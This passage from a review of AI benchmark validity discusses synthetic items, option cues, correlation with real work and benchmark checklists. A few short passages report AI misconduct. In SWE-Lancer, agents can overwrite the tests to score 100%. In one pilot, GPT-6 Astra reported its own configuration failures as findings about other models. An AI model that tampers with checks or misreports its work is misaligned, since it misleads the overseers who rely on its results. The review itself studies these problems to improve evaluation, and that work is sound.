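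Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared model-written items directly with human ones. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two crowdsourced reading benchmarks, CondaQA, which tests negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. It took many rounds of rewriting the prompts before most of the questions met the original guidelines, at 73% for CondaQA and 89% for DROP. Gill and colleagues discarded the invalid questions and tested five models on the rest:

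| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

The CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP.

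The models' ranking stayed the same on DROP but changed a lot on CondaQA, where GPT-4o went from last to first. On a stricter CondaQA score, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for four versions of the passage, Llama went from first to last. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 43 sets of passages, so some of that reordering may be due to chance.

The two versions also differ in how their questions were filtered. DROP's creators accepted only questions that an older model, BiDAF, couldn't answer, but Gill and colleagues applied no such rule to the generated ones. They also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which would have removed some confusing questions. Both choices make the generated version easier, so the table overstates the effect of changing the writer. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and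 a current one may write harder questions.

Reading the questions would not have revealed the problem. Sixteen language researchers compared human and generated questions without knowing which was which, and slightly preferred the generated ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and so followed the guidelines more closely. A review at release that checks only whether questions follow the guidelines may therefore favour the easier benchmark.

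### Adversarial filtering and HellaSwag

Some designers try to make a benchmark hard by keeping only material that a current model gets wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. An early example was *SWAG* (2018), in which a model reads a video caption and picks what happens next from four endings. One ending is real, and a language model wrote the others. The designers replaced wrong endings that a group of simple classifiers could spot from style alone, until the classifiers' accuracy fell from 60% to almost chance.

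BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, without the caption, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. SWAG's filter had removed only the cues that its own weak classifiers could detect.

They built HellaSwag as a harder replacement, using better models for both writing and filtering:

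1. Take a context and its real continuation from a video caption or a WikiHow article.
2. Have the original GPT write many false endings.
3. Split the items at random and train BERT on one part to tell real endings from false ones.
4. In the other part, replace the false endings that BERT spots easily.
5. Repeat with new splits until BERT's accuracy stops falling.
6. Have people read the results and replace any false ending that seems realistic.

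People scored 95.6% on the finished HellaSwag benchmark and BERT scored 47.3%. The filter also lowered the scores of other models of the time, including one that scored 59% on SWAG and 33% on HellaSwag. But RoBERTa, which came out two months after HellaSwag, scored 84.1% on it in Vania and colleagues' tests. Models' initial scores on a benchmark can be a poor guide to how long it will stay difficult if its designers lowered those scores by filtering against one model.

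HellaSwag could still separate strong models in 2021, but partly for the wrong reasons. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 items in the public validation set. Gemini found absurd wrong endings in 85.1% of them, including a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It also flagged language errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of items and in the correct endings of 24.1%. Two people checked a sample and agreed with Gemini about as much as they agreed with each other.

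The researchers then removed the context from the HellaSwag items and ran ten models again. On average, about 68% of predictions didn't change, and all ten models got the same 18% of items right. The 68% includes wrong answers that stayed wrong, so it isn't a measure of accuracy. Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy, for example, dropped from 84% to 62%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The context helps, but a model can get most of its score by recognising which ending is written sensibly.

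This weakness was visible in HellaSwag's design. Zellers and colleagues deliberately looked for endings that people would find ridiculous but that models of the time would accept. The test stops measuring common sense once models can recognise a nonsensical ending without reading the question. WinoGrande, where the options are single words, doesn't have this problem. Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8% on WinoGrande's two-option items without seeing the question, no better than chance.

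Filtering can also raise the share of wrong answer keys, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. A release page's claim that a benchmark is "hard for current models" is therefore a good sign only if the designers also checked the answer keys and ran a partial-input test with a stronger model than the one they used for filtering.

### Guessing from the options alone

HellaSwag is an extreme case, but many multiple-choice benchmarks give something away in their options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on a benchmark's own training set where there was one, and otherwise on half of the test items, then tested it on items it hadn't seen:

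| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Its creators reduced the score that untrained models could get from the endings alone, but a trained model did better on it than on HellaSwag. A benchmark can therefore pass a partial-input test with an untrained model and still contain cues.

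*MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. They lowered the blind-guessing score from 25% to 10%, but Chandak and colleagues' trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. Some of the cues are easy to see. In one entropy question, nine options are in joules per kelvin and the correct one is 0, with no unit.

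These figures show how much a model could gain by learning the cues in the answer options, but they don't measure how much current models gain from them. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw the options without the questions. A model that also sees the question may solve the problem without using the cues.

### The same questions without options

Chandak and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly by removing the answer options. Models wrote their own answers, and a second language model judged whether each matched the stored answer. This marking was reliable. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, a judge model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker.

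Scott's π measures agreement beyond chance as (P − E)/(1 − E), where P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. The matching model scored 0.97. Multiple-choice results for the same problems scored only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the tested model had picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself.

Answer options help a model even when they contain no stylistic cue. On the entropy question, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 joules per kelvin without seeing any options. That value isn't among the ten options, so a model that can see them has a reason to try again. Chandak and colleagues found that models often retry in this way, which makes their multiple-choice responses longer.

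Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?" The researchers therefore kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had one right answer, which left 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond and 493 from a sample of MMLU-Pro. Without the options, accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored about 60%. The questions were the same in both formats, so the change in format caused the drop.

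The order of the 17 models changed too. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when models had to write their own answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Only some of these changes were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 126 questions. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had been optimised for chat, but this is a guess about training that outsiders can't check. If it is right, a multiple-choice ranking could mislead someone choosing a model to write answers for users.

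The results may not apply equally to all subjects. The filter removed many law, history and psychology questions and left a set weighted towards science and engineering, where answers are often numbers.

### Format, difficulty and saturation

MMLU-Pro added answer options to MMLU, but it also removed easy and faulty questions and brought in harder ones that need more reasoning, so it can't provide the same evidence about format. Models scored lower on it than on MMLU, and rewording the prompt moved their scores by about 2% instead of 4–5%, but either result could come from the new questions or the added options.

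A cleaner experiment would keep the same questions and change only the number of options. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes one such variant, MMLU-Robust, which adds more plausible wrong options to MMLU-Pro's questions. Eltahir and colleagues tested models with 20 options instead of four, and their results suggest that longer lists mainly lower the scores of weaker models.

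Even strong models scored 20 points lower on GPQA-Diamond without the answer options, yet Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between closed-ended and open-ended benchmarks. Their sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and there are good reasons to expect the effect to be small.

Saturation depends on the gaps between the best models' scores. If removing the answer options lowers all those scores by about the same amount, the models remain tied, though further from the ceiling. Blind guessing narrows the gaps, but has little effect on how soon the models become hard to tell apart.

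Designers also adjust difficulty to suit the format. They usually test questions on current models to find ones that are hard enough. Because answer options make a question easier, designers of multiple-choice benchmarks can choose harder questions to compensate, so that scores start out similar to those on open-answer benchmarks. Format could then greatly affect how hard any given question is but have almost no effect on how long a benchmark lasts.

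Even where designers don't adjust the difficulty, a 20-point drop in scores may not last long. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose by 57 points in eight months. At that pace, models would make up the drop in about three months.

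## Correlation with performance outside the benchmark

When Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, the ranking of 17 models changed. Their experiment couldn't show which ranking was the better guide for choosing a model. Finding out would require comparing both rankings with an outcome outside the benchmark, such as whether a client would accept the model's work. Few researchers have compared benchmark scores with such outcomes, because the ones people care about are slow and expensive to measure.

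### Repaired commonsense benchmarks

If ambiguous items and memorised wording make a benchmark a poor guide to performance elsewhere, repairing it should make it a better one. Gevers and Daelemans tested this on four benchmarks of everyday knowledge and a repaired version of each, using 23 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from six families. The benchmarks test whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to (WinoGrande), how a scene continues (HellaSwag), how people are likely to react (Social IQa) and how objects work (Physical IQA).

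The same models also did eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm. The last two columns show each benchmark's average rank correlation with those tasks:

| Benchmark | Repaired version | Repair | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | WinoWhat | Reworded sentences | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | GoldenSwag | Cut from about 10,000 items to 1,500 | 0.340 | 0.335 |
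| Social IQa | Filtered Social IQa | Cut from about 2,000 items to 1,300 | 0.279 | 0.282 |
| Physical IQA | Physical IQA-RUP | Reworded questions | 0.379 | 0.373 |

None of the repairs reliably improved prediction. Three of the repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did, so they had little chance of predicting better. WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, did change the ranking, but it predicted worse on False Beliefs, the task where the difference was clearest. In False Beliefs, a model has to work out what a character wrongly thinks. WinoGrande's ranking correlated with it at 0.88 and WinoWhat's at 0.35. The rewording may have removed some memorised text, but it may also have changed what the items test, and the results don't separate these effects.

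The original benchmarks weren't good predictors of performance on outside tasks either. On average, a model's rank out of 23 differed by about six places between a benchmark and an outside task, compared with 7.7 places if the rankings were random. Only about one of a benchmark's top three models, on average, was also in the task's top three. Most of the agreement came from two tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP, which asks whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. Some of the correlations with a task about what speakers imply were negative.

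Gevers and Daelemans tested their predictions on unseen model families and measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Predictions based only on model size and scores on three benchmarks unrelated to common sense had an R² of -0.28 for False Beliefs and 0.04 for TRIP. Adding commonsense scores raised these to 0.48 and 0.45. For sarcasm and for a task about speakers' emotions, every version of the predictions had a negative R².

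The outside tasks had only 31 to 201 items, a serious limitation because chance lowers correlations measured on tests this small. On the 31-item task, the score of a model that gets half the answers right has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If chance moves the scores on an outside task about as much as the models truly differ, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57.

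All eight tasks were multiple-choice, like the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans scored both by checking which option the model assigned the highest probability, so no model had to write anything. They did this to keep the comparison uniform, but as a result the study measured how well one set of multiple-choice tests predicts another. They suspect that False Beliefs and TRIP were easiest to predict partly because those two tasks most resemble the benchmarks.

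### Why general ability makes benchmarks correlate

Even the correlation of 0.88 doesn't show that WinoGrande measures common sense. Larger and better-trained models do better on almost everything, so scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests share no particular skill. If a spelling test and a physics test each correlate at 0.8 with general ability and have no other connection, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

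A partial correlation removes this shared influence. If x is the benchmark, y the outside task and z general ability, the formula is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

If the spelling and physics tests correlated at 0.70, the result would be (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17, which is a weak correlation.

Gevers and Daelemans similarly adjusted for model size, model family and scores on the three unrelated benchmarks. None of the adjusted correlations was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. One of the unrelated benchmarks, a set of university maths and logic questions, also predicted False Beliefs, as would be expected if general ability affected both scores.

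The adjusted result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because controlling for so many variables uses up most of the information in 23 models. Even a single adjusted correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and the study tested dozens. Some estimates remained large, especially for HellaSwag and TRIP, so commonsense benchmarks may well carry information of their own that the study was too small to confirm.

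A buyer may not care why a benchmark predicts the outcome, but the reason matters more to anyone judging a benchmark by its construction. If general ability accounts for most of the correlation, a badly built benchmark can predict performance on real work about as well as a carefully built one, provided that better models score higher on both.

### Score format across 56 benchmarks

Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they share a format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with output-format problems, then calculated the rank correlation of the models' scores for every pair of the remaining 48.

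Correlations between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were often as high as those within each group. If the labels were accurate, the correlations within each group should have been higher. Safety benchmarks with the same label, by contrast, often gave conflicting results.

Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks on reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal of harmful requests by format into multiple-choice, written answers that a program matches against the key, and written answers that a language model judges. They then used a regression to estimate how much the correlation between two benchmarks depended on sharing a concept and how much on sharing a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a concept was no longer associated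 with a higher correlation.

The multiple-choice version of SGBench, a refusal benchmark, ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with written answers. A benchmark in which the model only picks the safe option could therefore mislead a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot will refuse dangerous requests.

The study compared benchmarks only with each other, so its results aren't direct evidence about real work. The benchmarks weren't built in matched sets that differed only in format, so format may overlap with other features. Benchmarks that use a model as judge may also agree because the judges share biases, such as favoring long answers. Desai and colleagues say they didn't control for general ability. That could explain why knowledge and reasoning looked alike, but it is less obvious why it would make format matter more than concept.

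The format result is still a reason to distrust a multiple-choice benchmark validated only against other multiple-choice tests. In an extreme example, *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) ranked models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism, then on HellaSwag items about the same subject. Some of the top models on the questions were close to last on the HellaSwag items. The two sets also differ in content, so format may not be the only cause.

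Desai and colleagues also found benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ is meant to measure social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym, the question is who is strong, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or through careless reading. BBQ's accuracy ranking correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Anyone who read a few items at release could have suspected this, but none of the usual five construction features would have revealed it.

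### Human ratings as a yardstick

Many developers want models that people like talking to, so human ratings are an obvious outcome to compare with benchmark scores. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) compared such ratings with scores on 160 benchmarks, counting parts of larger benchmarks separately. More than 2,000 paid raters read about 13,000 pairs of conversations, one with a Llama 2 chat model and one with GPT-3.5, and rated their preference on a seven-point scale. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings.

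This result is limited support for benchmarks because the study covered only four models, which were different sizes of Llama 2. Anything that improves with size will correlate strongly with anything else that does. Two rankings of four models can also match by chance, since there are only 24 possible orders. The study compared the 160 benchmarks with 55 categories of ratings, so about 370 of the 8,800 pairs would match perfectly even if every ranking were random.

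Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed the table of correlations and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all of it, but four models can produce at most three dimensions, whatever the data. They then predicted each model's ratings from the other three models, using about 150 benchmark scores. The predictions were close, but model size alone might have predicted the ratings nearly as well, and the researchers caution against reading too much into the result.

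Ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to draw out harmful or dishonest answers were exceptions, and went down as most benchmark scores went up. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into such answers. Human preference isn't a single outcome, so a benchmark could be a good guide to which model gives more helpful recipes but a misleading one to which model is safer.

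People also disagree about whether preference is a good yardstick. A cook can tell whether a recipe worked, but most raters can't check an answer about drug doses and may choose the one that sounds confident. Researchers often replace human raters with language models to save money, but this adds further biases, because the models can favour an answer based on its position or because they wrote it.

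How well a benchmark predicts preferences can depend on the judge. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models and used reward models to simulate people's preferences. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the average score on several benchmarks correlated at 0.15 with one reward model's helpfulness ranking and 0.04 with another's.

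Gutierrez and colleagues then weighted each benchmark question so that the overall score would match the preferences for a set of smaller models. On larger models that they hadn't used to set the weights, the correlation rose to 0.71 for the first reward model and 0.33 for the second. So the questions contained useful information that was missing from a plain average. But the weights were fitted to a reward model's preferences, and nobody has shown that the reweighted benchmark would predict what users prefer.

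### How a narrow range of models hides correlation

The correlations for large models are low partly because those models differ less from one another. A correlation depends on how much the models differ as well as on how good the benchmark is. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball fairly well in the general population but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

Let r be the correlation across all models, and u the spread of benchmark scores in a narrower group as a share of the spread among all models. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation within the narrower group is

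ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If a benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with performance outside the benchmark across all models, the same benchmark has a correlation of 0.46 among models whose scores vary a quarter as much, and 0.20 among models whose scores vary a tenth as much.

Gutierrez and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With the first reward model, the correlation for the plain average of benchmarks fell from 0.33 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.15 among those with at least 70 billion. The margins of error overlap, so the drop is only suggestive.

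Nearly any benchmark will look valid in a study that mixes tiny old models with large new ones. Nine of Gevers and Daelemans's 23 models belong to OPT and Pythia, two families from 2022 and 2023. But if a study includes only the five best models, even a good benchmark may look useless. Someone deciding between two leading models needs to know the correlation among leading models, because the correlation across a wide range of models will be far too optimistic.

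### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The same page gives results on other benchmarks for four models that have an index score. The last row, which isn't Anthropic's, shows each benchmark's rank correlation with the index:

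| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | AA-Briefcase (knowledge work) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 49.1% | 64.9% | 74.2% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 45.5% | 39.4% | 67.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 42.8% | 29.8% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 32.4% | 27.6% | 65.6% | 61.5% |
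| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A robotics simulation ranked four models in the same order as freelance projects did, while a benchmark of knowledge work matched that order much less closely. This is too little evidence to conclude that robotics is the best test of freelance ability. With four models, a random order would match perfectly one time in 24, and the three lower index scores are so close that their order could easily be due to chance. General ability could explain why Fable 5.2 came first in every column.

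The benchmarks were much worse at predicting the size of the differences. On FrontierCode, Opus 5.5 led Fable 5.1 by 13.1 points, but on the index it led by only 3.4. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points on FrontierCode and by 20 on the index. A buyer who looked only at the coding scores would have expected Fable 5.2 to be slightly better than Opus 5.5 at freelance work, but its success rate was almost twice as high.

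The index is itself a benchmark with a fixed set of projects, and developers now quote their scores on it when they launch models. It can still saturate, and developers can still train for it, even though it is close to paid work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results against the standard for employees. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

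In the next round, Hong (2026) similarly found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model can rank ahead of others on the index without being good enough to do the work unaided.

Models that tie on the index can differ on real tasks even if the index is a good guide. If the index correlates at 0.9 with performance on Epoch's tasks, and scores on those tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, two models with the same index score would still typically differ by about 12 points on the tasks. Comparing tied models is the extreme case of a narrow range, because their index scores don't vary at all. With only eleven tasks, a couple of unusual results can also change the average a lot.

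A combined score can also hide strengths that matter for a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks. A software company would have done better to look at the software score.

Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Models can rarely make this kind of mistake on a benchmark, because the benchmark's author has usually set up the experiment already and the model only has to answer.

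The best model can also depend on the mix of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they called it bad at software engineering. A different model might have ranked first if more of the tasks had involved programming. A benchmark's scores could therefore correlate well with performance on one mix of real work and poorly with performance on another.

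### Passing the tests and getting merged

In software, a natural outside outcome is whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, studied this for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

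Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still an average of 24 points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before it.

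The adjustment is rough because it relies on 47 patches. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the same 34% could become anything from 43% to 63% after adjustment. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the gap appeared in all three projects, and also when METR counted any patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the problem. The tests had missed these faults. OpenAI found the opposite problem in the same benchmark, where some tests were too strict. METR also looked for over-strict tests, but maintainers reviewed failed patches for only 27 tasks and would have accepted a failed patch for just one of them.

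Some progress on the tests didn't carry over to acceptance rates. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, against 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was hardly any higher. Most of the gain in passes came from patches with poor code quality. Across the five models, test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year. That trend is uncertain, because the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the range of chance, when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

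The models had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

An earlier METR study instead measured how long developers took to finish their work. It found that in early 2025, experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A patch may save a maintainer no time if they have to find and fix its faults.

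The cause of the merge gap was visible when the benchmark came out, because its description said that tests alone decided the score. Tests check what a program does but don't measure how readable it is to the next programmer. FrontierCode 2.0 tries to close this gap by scoring patches against maintainers' criteria. It is not yet known whether its scores predict acceptance better than ordinary tests do.

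### Medical exams and clinical work

Gutierrez and colleagues cite Alaa and colleagues (2025), who found that scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, correlated only weakly with models' clinical performance. A high exam score is therefore poor evidence that a model is ready for a clinic. One plausible reason for the weak correlation is that an exam question includes the relevant symptoms and test results, while a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A narrow range of models could also have weakened the correlation.

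Expert authorship may not be a reliable sign that a benchmark is valid. MedQA's questions come from medical exams written by experts, and such questions can be accurate and demanding without resembling a consultation.

### Which construction features these studies can test

Format is the best supported of the usual five features. Desai and colleagues compared formats across many benchmarks, and their results agree with an experiment by Chandak and colleagues that changed the format but kept the questions the same. Neither study measured performance outside the benchmarks. It is reasonable to expect a benchmark with written answers to predict performance on writing tasks better than a multiple-choice one, but the studies don't show how much better.

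The evidence on faulty items is weaker. Gevers and Daelemans compared benchmarks before and after repair, but the repairs addressed several problems at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong answer keys. Some repairs also left the main weakness in place. For example, a trained model can still work out most of GoldenSwag's answers from the endings alone. These repairs didn't help, but the flaws could still be harmful.

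GoldenSwag has 85% fewer items than HellaSwag but predicted the outside tasks equally well. Gutierrez and colleagues needed only about 1,500 of their 21,000 questions to reweight the benchmarks with little loss. But both studies used models of very different strength, and distinguishing two nearly equal models would take far more items.

None of these studies compared crowdworkers with experts, or copied items with new ones, while keeping the outside outcome the same. Researchers could start with the scores that Desai and colleagues released for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They could test the same models on a large set of real tasks, calculate each benchmark's correlation with the results, and check whether the correlations differ by author, source or format after controlling for general ability. The sample would be the 56 benchmarks, so the study could detect only large effects, as in Akhtar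 and colleagues' study of saturation. It would also have to be repeated with several kinds of work, because a feature that helps predict performance in coding may be irrelevant in medicine.

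## Checklists and screening tools that can be applied at release

It can take years to learn whether scores on a benchmark track performance on real work, and by then models may have saturated it. Several groups have therefore built tools for judging benchmarks early. Some are checklists that experts fill in from the documentation, and others are programs that look for faulty items. Their developers have mostly tested whether the tools find defects, and none seems to have tested whether a bad result predicts later saturation, contamination or weak criterion validity.

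### Rating the documentation

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from earlier literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. A benchmark gets 15 points for meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its makers only mention the issue, and 0 otherwise. An average of 10 counts as reasonably good.

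Some criteria concern construction, such as whether subject experts took part and whether the items carry a unique string that helps developers filter them out of training data. Others concern whether the benchmark lists a contact person or has comments in its code. All the criteria count equally, so a benchmark's makers can raise its score without changing any items.

Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks. At least two researchers scored each one and settled their differences by discussion, so the published scores don't show how often they had disagreed. MMLU came last with 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that leak rates were much higher for MMLU than for GPQA. But GPQA's Diamond set was highly saturated by late 2025, about two years after its release. Two benchmarks are far too few to test a scoring system, and Reuel and colleagues don't present theirs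 as a forecast. They left out construct validity because judging it would take experts in each field, and they list saturation and contamination among the problems that designers can't fully solve.

Bean and colleagues surveyed far more benchmarks but didn't give them scores. Their 29 experts answered 21 questions about each of 445 benchmark papers. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, whether or not it was good, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

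The same researchers wrote an eight-part checklist for benchmark designers, which includes defining the ability they want to measure, choosing items that represent it and reporting the limits of any data they reuse. One of their examples, about the maths competition AIME, is close to a prediction. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, and a benchmark made from them won't show how well models handle larger numbers. The checklist could have prompted a reader to look for this problem on release day, but the reader would have needed to know something about the exam to find it.

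Two reviewers independently rated 46 of the 445 papers in the survey by Bean and colleagues. The survey measured agreement beyond chance as (P − 1/q)/(1 − 1/q), where P is the share of identical answers and q is the number of possible answers. The average was 0.524, which for a yes/no question means agreeing 76% of the time. If every question had a right answer and the reviewers made independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 14% of the time. Such mistakes would mostly cancel out across the whole survey, but they matter a lot to someone judging one benchmark.

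Raters agree more when a checklist describes what earns each mark. In *MEQA*, Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) had three people rate nine cybersecurity benchmarks from 1 to 5 on 44 points. The raters gave identical marks on over 80% of the points and never differed by more than one, which gives 0.75 or higher on the same measure of agreement. The rubric also covers copied items. Questions taken from certification exams get a low mark for resistance to memorisation, and questions based on sources newer than a model's training data get a high one. The researchers didn't check whether the benchmarks with low marks leaked more, though this would be easy to do.

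### Checking how agent benchmarks score success

In an agent benchmark, a model uses tools such as a web browser to complete a task, and a program checks the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for these benchmarks. It asks whether a model needs the intended ability to do the task, whether passing the check means that the model did it, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in the checks and all ten had gaps in reporting. The main text of the paper doesn't say how well raters agreed, but the researchers confirmed the flaws with experiments:

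| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | Scores are about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Tasks depend on live websites | Score of one leading agent is 28 points too low |

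The agent that did nothing on τ-bench beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

Someone using the checklist could have predicted one of OSWorld's failures. The checklist says designers should freeze the whole environment at release, and a benchmark that relies on live websites will stop working properly as the sites change. By the time Zhu and colleagues tested OSWorld, website changes had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks.

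However, they applied the checklist to the ten benchmarks after those benchmarks had already misled people. They had also based the checklist partly on a study of 17 benchmarks and their known faults, and chose the ten from those 17. The high number of failures is therefore weak evidence of how well the checklist would work on new benchmarks.

Work on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, shows how a checklist can help. Its scoring program counted one type of database attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points until researchers fixed it.

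### Screening items from their text

Other tools check the items one by one. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions, using language models as judges. Its only inputs are the items, their answers and web search results, so it doesn't need results from the models that the benchmark will compare.

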